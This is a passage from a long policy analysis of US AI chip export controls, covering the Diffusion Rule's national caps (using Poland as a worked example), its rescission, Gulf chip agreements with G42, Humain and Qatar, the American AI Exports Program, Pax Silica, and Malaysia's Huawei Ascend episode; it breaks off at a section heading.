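The cap was large by the standards of 2023 but small by those of 2026. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100s, and the cap would have allowed Poland about six times their combined processing power. In March 2026, xAI's Colossus 2 data centre had the equivalent of about 280,000 H100s. Poland's whole allowance to the end of 2027 would have been about 18% of that.

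The cap was only one of several routes by which chips could reach Poland, and BIS set a separate limit for each.

| Route into Poland | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for the whole country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| The same, if Poland's government gave security assurances | up to 1,580 million | 99,800 |
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
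| One approved Polish data-centre company, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| One approved Polish data-centre company, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

BIS called an approved company a "validated end user". A Polish company with this status could have installed more than six times as many chips by 2027 as the rest of the country could license. Its chips did not count towards the national cap, and several companies in one country could hold the status. Small orders did not count towards the cap either, according to CSIS. Ten Polish universities that each bought the small-order maximum in 2025, 2026 and 2027 would have received 807 million TPP, slightly more than the national cap.

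American and other favoured-country cloud companies could apply for a broader status that let them build data centres in almost any country under a single authorisation. A company with this status could keep no more than 25% of its total computing power outside the favoured countries, and no more than 7% in any one country of the middle group. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

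Under the 7% limit, a company with the equivalent of one million H100s could have put 70,000 in Poland, more than Poland's own cap, while a company with 200,000 could have put 14,000 there. This favoured the largest clouds, because a company needed about 713,000 H100-equivalents worldwide before its Polish share matched the national cap. A company could have reached the full 7% in only three countries, since the 25% limit would have left it 4% for a fourth.

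Poland could have received far more than the 50,000 chips that critics often cited, because that cap applied only to companies that neither had the approved status nor rented from a company that did. Getting the status was hard for a local company. Four American departments would review the application, and BIS wanted details of any dealings with Chinese military or government bodies. Cheap Chinese networking equipment was common in these countries' data centres, and CSIS expected replacing it to be complex and costly. The big American cloud companies already had the security staff and monitoring systems that the rule required.

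### The control on model weights

BIS also created a control on the weights of closed AI models whose training had taken more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It used the amount of computation as a stand-in for capability because nobody had agreed on a better measure. CSIS estimated that training the leading models of 2023 and early 2024, such as GPT-4, took about a tenth of that computation.

BIS would apply a presumption of denial to licences for sending such weights outside the favoured countries. It argued that a single theft could be permanent, because a terrorist group or hostile government could copy the file and remove the developer's safeguards. Companies from the favoured countries that met security standards could still store weights abroad, except in embargoed countries. Customers everywhere could keep using the models over the network, and BIS wrote that it was imposing no new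 restrictions on this. Seventeen months later, the Commerce Department cut off this kind of access to two Anthropic models.

The control also applied to models trained outside the United States. If a Polish company had trained a closed model above the threshold in Warsaw on Nvidia chips, American law would have covered the model's weights, because BIS treated the chips as a major component of the plant that produced those weights.

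BIS exempted open-weight models. It judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed their risks for the time being, and it knew of none trained above the threshold. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since there would be little reason to steal a model when a better one was freely available. This exemption would have covered more models as open ones improved. It is the foreign availability test from older export law, applied continuously, and it would have protected American developers from controls that no longer achieved anything. BIS wrote no equivalent for chips. In January 2025 it hardly needed one, because no foreign supplier offered comparable chips in quantity, but that could have changed during the years the rule was meant to last.

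### What the caps were for

BIS controlled sales to countries that posed no threat themselves partly because Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips where no licence was required, and because any exported chip could be diverted. CSIS describes the caps as an admission that American officials could not police every buyer. A smaller total supply in the middle group would leave fewer spare chips to smuggle.

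BIS also wanted the largest training sites to be in the United States and allied countries. Cloud companies tend to build where electricity is cheap and governments offer incentives, and CSIS notes that these places are not always reliably aligned with Washington. BIS accepted that American companies needed some data centres abroad, so it limited the share located there instead of forbidding them. It set the ceilings for approved local companies about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought a leading model would need.

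That forecast held up fairly well. The ceiling for the first quarter of 2026 was 1,899 million TPP, or about 120,000 H100s, when the leading site, Colossus 2, had the equivalent of about 280,000. An approved company in Poland would have been limited to well under half of Colossus 2's computing power, which is roughly the gap BIS intended if the largest clusters more than double every year.

The remaining aim was to trade access for security. A government could double its country's cap by giving assurances, and a company could escape the cap by submitting to inspection and monitoring. The larger ambition was a global AI ecosystem led by the United States, and Heim (2025) asked in the subtitle of *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the think tank RAND, whether export controls could create one. On this reading, the rule was partly an offer of American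 chips to countries whose data centres would follow American standards and drop Chinese equipment.

The offer of higher caps ended soon after it began. In late February 2025, BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), the official list of country groups, still listed no countries under the heading for higher caps.

### Objections from companies and from Brussels

On the day BIS released the rule, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice-president for government affairs, argued that it would weaken American competitiveness without making the country safer. Nvidia would have lost sales in about 120 countries, so its opposition was predictable.

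Oracle's executive vice-president, Ken Glueck, warned in a series of blog posts from December 2024 to February 2025 that the policy would hand much of the world market to Chinese companies. CSIS thought Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably break the 7% limit. A larger cloud company could have made the same investment and stayed within it.

Microsoft was better placed to benefit, because it already had the security systems the rule required and could have used the broad authorisation to win customers from local rivals. Its president, Brad Smith, still asked the Trump administration in February 2025 to remove the caps on middle-group countries but keep the security standards. He argued that customers in countries such as Poland and Switzerland would doubt whether they could buy more American capacity when they needed it, and would look to China. This objection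 is more persuasive than Nvidia's or Oracle's because Microsoft supported part of the rule, though it also had sales to lose in capped countries.

The European Commission objected to the rule's division of the EU. Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that all member states should be able to buy chips without limits. Goods normally move freely within the EU, but a Spanish company that bought chips under the exemption could not have passed them on to a Portuguese one without American permission.

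### Two predictions about substitutes

Critics often predicted both that Huawei would quickly sell capped countries the chips that Nvidia could not, and that governments would learn from the caps not to rely on the United States, whether or not anyone could replace Nvidia yet.

CSIS rejected the first for the short term, judging Huawei at least one or two generations behind in both chip performance and manufacturing. Later production estimates support its conclusion, since Huawei could not make enough chips even for Chinese customers. It might have equipped one or two showcase data centres for political reasons, but it could not have supplied a market the size of the middle group.

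The second prediction, which does not depend on Huawei, is that some countries in the middle group might build a modest set of their own chips, data centres and models, good enough for most purposes and free of American control. CSIS argued that governments had seen American rules grow by almost a thousand pages in 30 months, from a policy aimed at China to one that covered nearly everyone. It expected countries in the middle group to try to join the favoured countries before any turned to this "Third Way". The shift would be slow, with countries "de-risking" from the United States as Western governments recommend doing with China.

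Open-weight models would have made this easier, and the rule gave developers a reason to release them by exempting published weights. A company in a capped country that trained a strong model on American chips would have needed a licence to send the weights abroad, unless it published them. CSIS pointed out that China was already the largest contributor of open models, so a rule meant to secure American leadership might have strengthened a Chinese-led alternative.

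Defenders replied that the caps hardly mattered, because more than 75% of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States and the favoured countries. CSIS answered that countries would resent being forbidden to compete even if they were unlikely to win, however few chips they would actually have bought. This is politically plausible, but CSIS had no survey or purchasing data to support its forecast of how governments would feel and what they would pay for as a result.

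The economic model of Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger gives some support to the forecast, because in it a dominant supplier keeps more power by promising in advance to limit its demands. BIS tried to be predictable by publishing caps three years ahead, but it declined to set any beyond 2027. A data centre begun in 2026 would have needed replacement chips after 2027, and its owner could not have known whether Washington would allow them.

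CSIS conceded that the caps might be worth their drawbacks if very advanced AI was only two or three years away. It objected mainly if Washington wanted lasting control of the world's AI industry. Amodei and the critics of chip controls for China disagree over the same question of timing.

### How the rule ended

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its enforcement staff not to apply it. According to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, officials called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement. At the same time, the department issued new guidance about Chinese access to chips. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* concluded that BIS had, for the moment, accepted the critics' argument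 that broad limits would leave a gap for competitors to fill. The administration began negotiating with individual governments instead, starting in the Gulf.

The announcement did not repeal the rule, because BIS has to publish a new regulation to repeal an existing one, which it took 18 months to do. The web version said the department had announced a rescission, while the PDF said it had "initiated" one.

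Meanwhile, BIS drafted a broader replacement. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reported that BIS sent the White House a final rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" on 26 February 2026. The official description, written in 2025, said BIS would rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule and create "a more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI securely abroad. BIS withdrew the draft on 13 March and never published it. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on a personal blog that follows official notices, could not explain why.

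Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the May 2025 announcement was a rule that Congress should have been able to review. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on 12 May, concluded that it was. Commerce had suspended the Diffusion Rule for everyone without sending the suspension to Congress, and the rule was still legally in force.

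An exporter that had sold 60,000 H100s to a Polish company since May 2025 had relied on a press release and arguably broken the law. The law firm Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking their sales against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case. The government was unlikely to prosecute anyone for ignoring a rule it had told them to ignore, but a later administration might decide differently.

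The half-repeal also caused confusion about an older licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China, because the Diffusion Rule had rewritten the part of the regulations that contained it. Exporters asked whether BIS had stopped enforcing the requirement, so BIS repeated it in May 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

The formal rescission took effect on 19 November 2026, as part of the rule on remote access. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described that rule as the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. The rule deleted the worldwide licence requirement, the national caps and the control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept an exception for companies that make or store chips. BIS also kept its worldwide jurisdiction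 over AI chips made abroad, so Washington could bring back a worldwide licence requirement without first claiming authority over the chips.

The new rule is looser than the old one for most of the world. A Polish company can again buy any number of chips without a licence. BIS added licence requirements for only five countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand) and exempted American-owned companies there if the exporter reports the sale. American cloud companies therefore keep an advantage over local companies there, and the 7% limit no longer applies to them.

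The new rule is stricter for Chinese customers, since its threshold of 12 million TPP is only about 760 H100s. Under the Diffusion Rule, a single buyer in Poland could have bought more than twice that amount each year without a licence. BIS has moved from limiting everyone's chips to restricting them based on who uses them. This offends fewer governments but requires BIS to know much more about what happens inside foreign data centres. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

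### The evidence the rule left behind

The caps never blocked a sale, so nobody knows whether Polish companies would have bought Huawei's chips, waited, applied for approved status or rented from Microsoft. Renting was probably the most likely outcome, since it required no new equipment or permission. The sellers' warnings were predictions by firms with money at stake. They are evidence that sellers feared losing customers, but not of how many would have left.

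The claim about hedging is slightly easier to test, because governments could react to the announcement alone. Spain was in the favoured group and Portugal was not, although they are neighbours and both belong to the EU and NATO. A researcher could compare how much each spent on national data centres and models before and after January 2025. But the threat of caps lasted only four months, so finding no difference would be weak evidence about what years of caps would have done. A difference would also be hard to interpret, because governments have since seen the US change its policy on sales to China and cut off foreign users of two American models.

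The benefits are just as uncertain. If Rhodium is right about how heavily Chinese companies rely on smuggled and rented American chips, BIS was right to worry about chips outside China, but that does not show that caps would have stopped the smuggling and renting. Each new buyer could have received up to 1,700 H100s a year with only its own certificate and a notice to BIS, so 30 shell companies could have collected about 51,000 in a year, more than Poland's national cap. Huawei had already used intermediaries to get processors from TSMC.

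## Selling instead of restricting: the Gulf agreements and the American AI Exports Program

In May 2025, the same week it dropped the Diffusion Rule's caps, the Trump administration announced its first large AI agreements in the Gulf. The new policy was to sell American AI technology widely so that other countries would depend on it, with conditions to keep the chips away from China. Washington has since approved hundreds of thousands of chips for the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and set up a program to help American companies sell complete AI systems abroad.

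### Market share as the measure of success

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI while this policy took shape, proposed judging the AI race by market share. He argued that the United States will have won if most of the world runs on American chips and models in five years, and lost if most of it runs on Huawei chips and Chinese models. Sacks reasoned from the software business, where developers write for the platform with the most users and users choose the platform with the most applications. Huang uses the same reasoning to argue for selling to China.

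Supporters expect buyers' dependence on American AI to last. The Washington Examiner opinion article *America has a plan to win the AI export race* argues that a country that builds its hospitals or power grid on American AI adopts American standards for privacy and security, and that the choice is almost impossible to reverse. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that Washington should use American companies' dominance to advance U.S. economic and security interests. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* supports combining selling with restricting, arguing that promoting American AI in other countries, alongside controls on China, can protect the United States at home.

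This case is easier to make for Saudi Arabia than for China, because a sale to Riyadh does not directly equip a rival's armed forces. But Huawei's chip shortage weakens the case for now. Huawei could not fill its Chinese orders in 2025, so it could not have equipped a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi either, and Washington could have insisted on strict terms there with little risk of losing the sale. Sacks's argument therefore depends on whether customers who bought American chips earlier will stay with them once Huawei can deliver in volume.

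### What G42 gave up for access

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company. G42 used to buy equipment from Huawei and invest in Chinese technology companies. In late 2023, under American pressure, its chief executive said it would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not keep working with both sides. It also sold its Chinese shareholdings. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company. ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), a Russian trade report that draws on the American press, says G42 is thought to have promised the US government to end all dealings with China in return for advanced chips.

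No Gulf company is known to have made a bigger concession over AI than G42, which made it because Washington could refuse it advanced chips. The United States had recently begun to require licences for such chips going to the UAE, so G42 had to choose between the United States and China before it could buy large numbers of them. The episode also counts against the claim that choosing a supplier is almost irreversible, because G42 removed its Chinese equipment when it had a strong enough reason. However, its data centres were then much smaller than the ones it is building now.

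American doubts about G42 continued. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) suggests that the company's reported ties to Huawei were one reason for the State Department's caution in 2025. According to ServerNews, the delays lasted long enough for Huawei to try to sell the UAE its own AI chips.

### From announcements to chips

President Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE in mid-May 2025. In Abu Dhabi, he and the UAE's president unveiled a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus, beginning with a 1-gigawatt data centre. G42 would build the campus with American partners. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such project outside the United States. Saudi Arabia had just founded its own AI company, Humain, which is owned by its Public Investment Fund. Humain announced large purchases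 from American chipmakers.

The Gulf governments promised investment in return. The UAE pledged about $1.4 trillion over ten years, though Middle East Eye's *US approves AI chip exports* notes that such loose pledges are hard to track. The first licences for the UAE followed in October 2025. In November the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls this approach "compute diplomacy".

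The approvals were small compared with the Gulf companies' ambitions. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had advertised 600,000 over three years. Just Security estimates that 35,000 GB300s fill a 100-megawatt data centre, so the whole 5-gigawatt campus would need about 1.75 million. The approvals look larger when compared with the Diffusion Rule's limits. At about 60,000 TPP each, 35,000 GB300s total 2.1 billion TPP, so G42 alone could buy more than two and a half times what the rule would have let the entire UAE license by the end of 2027. That total is also about a third more than the rule's ceiling for an approved local data-centre company at the end of 2025.

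Deliveries took longer still. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department reportedly held back licences until the UAE acted on its investment pledges, while members of Congress repeated intelligence warnings about the country's relationship with China. By early July 2026, G42 had received only a "first batch" of unstated size. Humain received at least some chips in December 2025, and Saudi government services were reportedly using them.

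Some of the planned construction is now complete. In October 2026 Humain expanded its Nvidia deal by 84 megawatts, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). In December builders finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus (Nagraj, *UAE–US AI Campus*, 2026). Filling both would take about 70,000 GB300s, twice what G42 could buy under its November 2025 approval. The rest would have to come from American tenants or be bought under the easier terms that the UAE obtained in July 2026.

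| Date | Buyer | Chips authorised | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | G42 (UAE) | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | Security and reporting |
| November 2025 | Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | Security and reporting |
| July 2026 | UAE government, G42 and its affiliate Core42, eight American companies in the UAE | No limit | G42 and Core42 must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or reapply |
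| November 2026 | QAI, Qatar's national AI company | Up to 100,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028 | Physical security, remote access, customer checks |
| November 2026 | American companies' data centres in Qatar | Up to 200,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028 | The same |

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) values the Qatari chips at tens of billions of dollars. American companies will run two-thirds of them, and an American customer will use about 60% of Humain's October expansion. The Gulf's role is therefore partly to supply land, electricity and capital for American computing. This arrangement gives Washington good control over who uses the chips, but it is weak evidence of whether Qataris or Saudis will come to depend on American AI. It also makes American companies depend on the Gulf governments that host their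 equipment.

### Licence-free chips for the UAE

In July 2026 BIS gave the UAE a status that no other Middle Eastern country has, including Israel and Saudi Arabia. It took the country off two lists of destinations that raise concerns about missiles and chemical and biological weapons, and put it in a group of close allies. The UAE government, including its armed forces, can now receive AI chips without a licence. So can G42, Core42 and eight American companies with operations there (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI). Any other company in the UAE still needs a licence or BIS's approval, and the commerce secretary must decide on requests for approval within 30 days.

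In *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's help during the American war against Iran, its trade with and investment in the United States, and its own export control system. The Hindustan Times (2026) described the chips as a reward for supporting the war. BIS expected the change to save only about 50 licence applications a year, so the earlier delays probably came from disputes over a few very large orders rather than the volume of paperwork.

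BIS relied on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which remained in the regulations, to control exports to everyone else in the UAE. Elsewhere, officials enforced it only for countries that had needed licences before the rule and for companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) points out this oddity and stresses that the approvals do not override the licence requirements for Chinese-owned companies, or for chips that a seller knows will train models for Chinese military intelligence.

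G42's approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the company has become American by then. BIS did not define "American company", though Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. American ownership would give Washington more direct authority over G42's operations and turn one of America's largest foreign AI customers into an American supplier.

The Trump family's business interests make the deal harder to judge. Just Security notes that before the Commerce Department approved G42's first chips, Sheikh Tahnoon bought a half-billion-dollar stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by the Trump family and the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. Trump reported $263 million of income from selling a share of the company, according to ServerNews. The timing does not prove that the investment influenced the approvals,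 and the war could also explain them. But a later administration or Congress could reverse a decision that looks like a personal favour, and Emirati planners have to allow for that.

### Chinese access and a region at war

Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reports that earlier administrations refused the UAE this status because they feared advanced technology would leak to China. Sacks thought people exaggerated the risk of smuggling from large data centres. He argued that the server racks are about eight feet tall and weigh around two tons, so an inspector can visit and count them. This is a good argument for a known site such as the Abu Dhabi campus, especially as BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, but a weaker one for small traders in a country that handles much of the region's re-export business.

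Counting racks also cannot detect remote access. Just Security warned in summer 2026 that Washington had limited Chinese remote use through conditions on individual licences, and that those limits disappeared when the approved companies no longer needed licences. The November 2026 rule restores some of that control. Its threshold of 12 million TPP for Chinese customers equals about 200 GB300s, a tiny part of a 100-megawatt data centre. American officials must still find out who the tenants are, and the July rule gave them less visibility into G42's business. Just Security also expects the weights of American models stored there to be harder to protect.

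Iranian attacks on data centres added a danger that export officials had not had to consider before. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026, it struck back at the Gulf monarchies, and data centres in Bahrain and the UAE were among its first targets. Just Security reported that summer that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in July after a ceasefire collapsed. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened the Abu Dhabi campus by name in a video.

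The war has also removed much of the Gulf's economic advantage. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE, compared with two years in the United States. Just Security assumed a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance costing 0.5% of the investment each year. On those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE probably earns less than one in the United States. The delay may cost the most, because AI chips lose value quickly while the building is unfinished. Recruitment is also harder, since only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists studied in the country and the rest can leave more easily.

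Supporters had hoped that American data centres would give Washington a reason to defend the Gulf and would tie the Gulf states to the United States. The attacks showed that the data centres can also become targets for Iranian missiles. An American company that puts computing capacity in the Gulf gets cheap energy, but it also exposes that capacity to the region's wars.

### The American AI Exports Program

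The Gulf agreements depended on national leaders and very large sums, and the administration wanted something more routine for other countries. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order that gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the American AI Exports Program. Consortia of companies would offer foreign buyers a "full-stack" package, and the government would help sell it. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* lists the Export-Import Bank, the International Development Finance Corporation, the Trade and Development Agency and the State Department among the agencies involved.

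A package has to cover every layer of an AI system: the hardware, the data pipelines and labelling, the models, the security measures, and applications for uses such as health care. The order also lets American-led consortia include companies from allied countries, such as a Japanese data-centre manufacturer or a German security firm. In return, American diplomats promote the chosen packages to foreign governments, export officials review their licence applications faster, and agencies refer them for federal financing ahead of others.

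Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described delays and some confusion in the program before the Commerce Department called for proposals on 1 April 2026, more than eight months after the order. Companies had until 30 June to apply. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026) reported 78 applications.

On 16 November 2026 the department named the first 33 consortia. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, after the administration's term for AI. American commercial diplomats will show foreign customers the 33 packages, which officials call a "menu", according to Stan (2026) in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. On 30 November applications opened for a second phase, in which a company can seek support for a single deal without offering every layer.

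The business software company Salesforce leads one of the 33. Its package runs on Salesforce's own cloud system on American infrastructure. Its subsidiary Informatica manages the data, and a mix of Salesforce's and other companies' models runs the AI agents. A foreign ministry could buy the package without owning any AI chips, so it raises few of the security problems of a Gulf data centre. But it also gives the ministry less independence, because the service depends on servers subject to American law. In June 2026, while the program was still taking applications, the Commerce Department cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models for 18 days.

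### Deals that would have happened anyway

In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil criticise the program for its lack of strategy. They argue that the government should use it as a tool of economic statecraft, and warn against merely approving deals that companies would pursue on their own. Economists call the difference a subsidy makes its additionality. If the Export-Import Bank helps to finance ten data centres and companies would have built eight of them anyway, the program has added only two.

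The criticism is convincing because American AI companies already have many foreign customers. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) finds it unclear whether companies need the program, since their worldwide distribution mostly works well. It warns that companies may take government help for sales they had already planned, or that officials may claim such sales as political successes. When Salesforce joined the program, it said its technology already supported government work in more than 30 countries. Even the America First Policy Institute, in arguing for the program, notes that American companies have led the world semiconductor market since 1997, a lead they gained without the program.

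Officials have pointed to the number of applications. David Fogel, the assistant secretary of commerce for global markets, told a congressional hearing in July 2026 that it was about three times what his department had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). High demand shows that companies value faster licences and cheap credit, but they would apply for these even if their sales didn't depend on them. At the same hearing, the Commerce Department reported $428 billion in 2025 deals that its clients had verified. Clients can verify that a deal took place and that officials helped, but this doesn't establish whether the deal would have happened without that help.

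Before the program opened, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a stricter test under which public money would support only strategically important exports that the market would not otherwise deliver (CNAS, 2025). It also favoured affordable projects designed around the buyer's needs, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment so that China would have less to sell in the same countries. The proposal would direct help to places where a Chinese bundle of hardware and software is cheaper and American companies see too little profit to compete. The November phase for single deals could move the program toward or away from this approach, because a small company can seek help with a sale in a poor country and a large one can seek help with a sale it has nearly closed.

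Staffing will limit what the program can do. The Foreign Commercial Service, which runs it overseas, has about 200 people and offices at roughly a third of American diplomatic posts. Fogel said that these offices cover about 95% of the world's economic output. The posts without an office are therefore mostly in small or poor economies, where public help would make the most difference.

*America's AI Exports Program*, a paper from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, suggests making American packages more acceptable to governments that want control over their own systems by placing more infrastructure in the buyer's country and using confidential computing, which keeps data unreadable to whoever operates the machine. It also recommends requiring basic security measures whenever a package gives a foreign country direct access to a lot of computing capacity, and setting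 benchmarks for success in advance.

### Pax Silica

The State Department has tried to bring sellers and buyers into one political group. The first governments signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 11 December 2025. The initiative, led by Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, covers the supply chain from critical minerals and factories to computing capacity and data infrastructure. Semafor's *Qatar and UAE join Trump administration’s Pax Silica agreement* (2026) listed Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea as members, and described the initiative as part of an effort to get allies to stop working with rivals such as China.

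Qatar signed the Pax Silica declaration in January 2026, and the UAE was due to follow. Helberg said the program aims to safeguard the full supply chain, in a Reuters interview published in The Financial Express' *Qatar and UAE to join US-led effort to bolster technology supply chain* (2026). According to the article, the program also has a wider purpose of bringing Israel and Gulf states into the same economic framework. *Qatar and the United States Sign the "Pax Silica" Declaration*, from Qatar's Ministry of Commerce and Industry, instead emphasises gaining partners in semiconductors, cybersecurity and digital technology, and making Qatar's economy less dependent on a few industries.

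Pax Silica matters most because it includes suppliers such as Japan and South Korea, which make equipment and memory that China wants. Their cooperation could limit the sales by allied companies that undercut American controls, but the declaration is a political statement, and each government still decides what its companies may export. Israel, the UAE and Qatar deepened their cooperation with Washington in November 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). On 23 November Washington authorised the export of up to 300,000 chips to Qatar, and a week later Nvidia announced that its partners planned to install more than 200,000 chips in Israel by 2030 (Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026)).

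### What would count as evidence of loyalty

If sales create lasting alignment, a buyer of American chips should keep buying them once Huawei offers something comparable at a lower price. It should also make sacrifices on America's behalf, such as turning away Chinese tenants, and remain a customer after Washington changes its rules without warning. The Gulf states have not yet faced the first test, because Huawei cannot supply them in volume. Their purchases show that American chips are good and available, but are not evidence of loyalty.

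The UAE's support in the war with Iran may not have resulted from the AI partnership, since the UAE had been a security partner for decades and had its own reasons to oppose Iran. The order of events also counts against Sacks's argument, because the UAE helped first and received unrestricted chips afterwards. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments in return for the July rule and no visible concessions over China or Russia. G42's break with its Chinese suppliers remains the best example of changed behaviour, and it came when chips were hard to get.

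Gulf investors are also backing alternatives to American suppliers. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, increased its stake in a data centre near Paris built around the French developer Mistral, and Saudi Aramco has invested in the French quantum computing company Pasqal. Nvidia is a partner in the Paris project, so by Sacks's measure the project adds to the American share in chips, but it helps a rival to American models. A data centre full of Nvidia chips can also run Chinese models, so American market share can rise in chips while it falls in models.

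The Commerce Department could test the exports program more directly, because it has records of all 78 applications. It could compare the later foreign sales of the 33 chosen consortia with those of the other 45. The chosen ones were presumably stronger to begin with, so the fairest comparison would be between those that narrowly succeeded and those that narrowly missed. The test would take several years, and it would measure sales rather than alignment. To measure alignment, researchers could track how much new Chinese equipment the buyers' governments install and compare that with the amount installed in similar countries that bought no package.

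G42's April 2027 deadline will provide earlier but more limited evidence. If the company's owners hand majority control to American investors, the UAE will have given up a great deal for access to American chips. If BIS extends the approval without that transfer, other buyers will learn that the conditions on American chips are negotiable.

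## Malaysia and the rented data centres of Southeast Asia

Malaysia is a good test of whether countries outside the American-Chinese rivalry will turn to Chinese chips. The southern state of Johor, next to Singapore, has a large cluster of data centres, some of which rent American chips to Chinese companies. The government appeared ready to build a national AI system on Huawei's chips in May 2025 and again in September 2026, and American officials objected both times.

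### The announcement of May 2025

On 19 May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, launched a national AI programme and announced that Malaysia would be the first country to run Huawei's Ascend servers "at national scale", with 3,000 units by 2026. According to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack*, the Malaysian company Skyvast ran the programme's first cloud on eight Ascend chips, about as many as one ordinary server holds, and offered a DeepSeek model.

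Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025) reported that Malaysia distanced itself from the speech a day later. Teo's office withdrew the remarks without giving a reason. David Sacks had already used them to suggest that the administration had acted "just in time" in dropping the Diffusion Rule's caps six days before the speech, according to Malay Mail (2025). The timing makes American pressure a likely reason for the retraction, though neither government confirmed it.

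The Malaysian trade ministry then said the government had no part in the project. It promised to respect export control laws but also claimed a "sovereign right" to set its own policy (The Star, *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies*, 2025). A Huawei spokesman said the company had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. The project may have been an early attempt to prepare for the caps, since planning probably began while they were still due to take effect, but eight chips are weak evidence of demand.

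### How a Huawei chip could break American law

The Commerce Department issued a warning about Ascend chips on 13 May 2025, the day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule. The department first wrote in its press release that "using Huawei Ascend chips anywhere in the world violates U.S. export controls". Officials soon replaced this with a milder warning to industry about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including particular Ascend models.

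BIS thinks Huawei's suppliers probably used American tools without the licences required by the foreign direct product rule. General Prohibition 10 bars anyone from buying, using, financing or servicing an item they know was made or supplied in breach of the export rules. A ministry that runs a Huawei Ascend chip could therefore commit a violation even if no American company is involved and the chip never enters the United States.

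BIS's first wording went too far, because the prohibition depends on what the user knows. This makes less difference in practice than it seems to, since a buyer who has read BIS's guidance would find it hard to plead ignorance. BIS's case is fairly strong for chips that contain processors TSMC made for Huawei's intermediaries. For chips made by SMIC, it would have to rely on the presence of American machines in SMIC's factories.

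BIS cannot easily punish a ministry in Kuala Lumpur, but it can blacklist the company that runs the ministry's servers or block that company's next order from Nvidia. China's commerce ministry made the decision to comply harder when it warned on 21 May 2025 that anyone helping to enforce the American measure might break Chinese anti-sanctions law.

### The $494 million project

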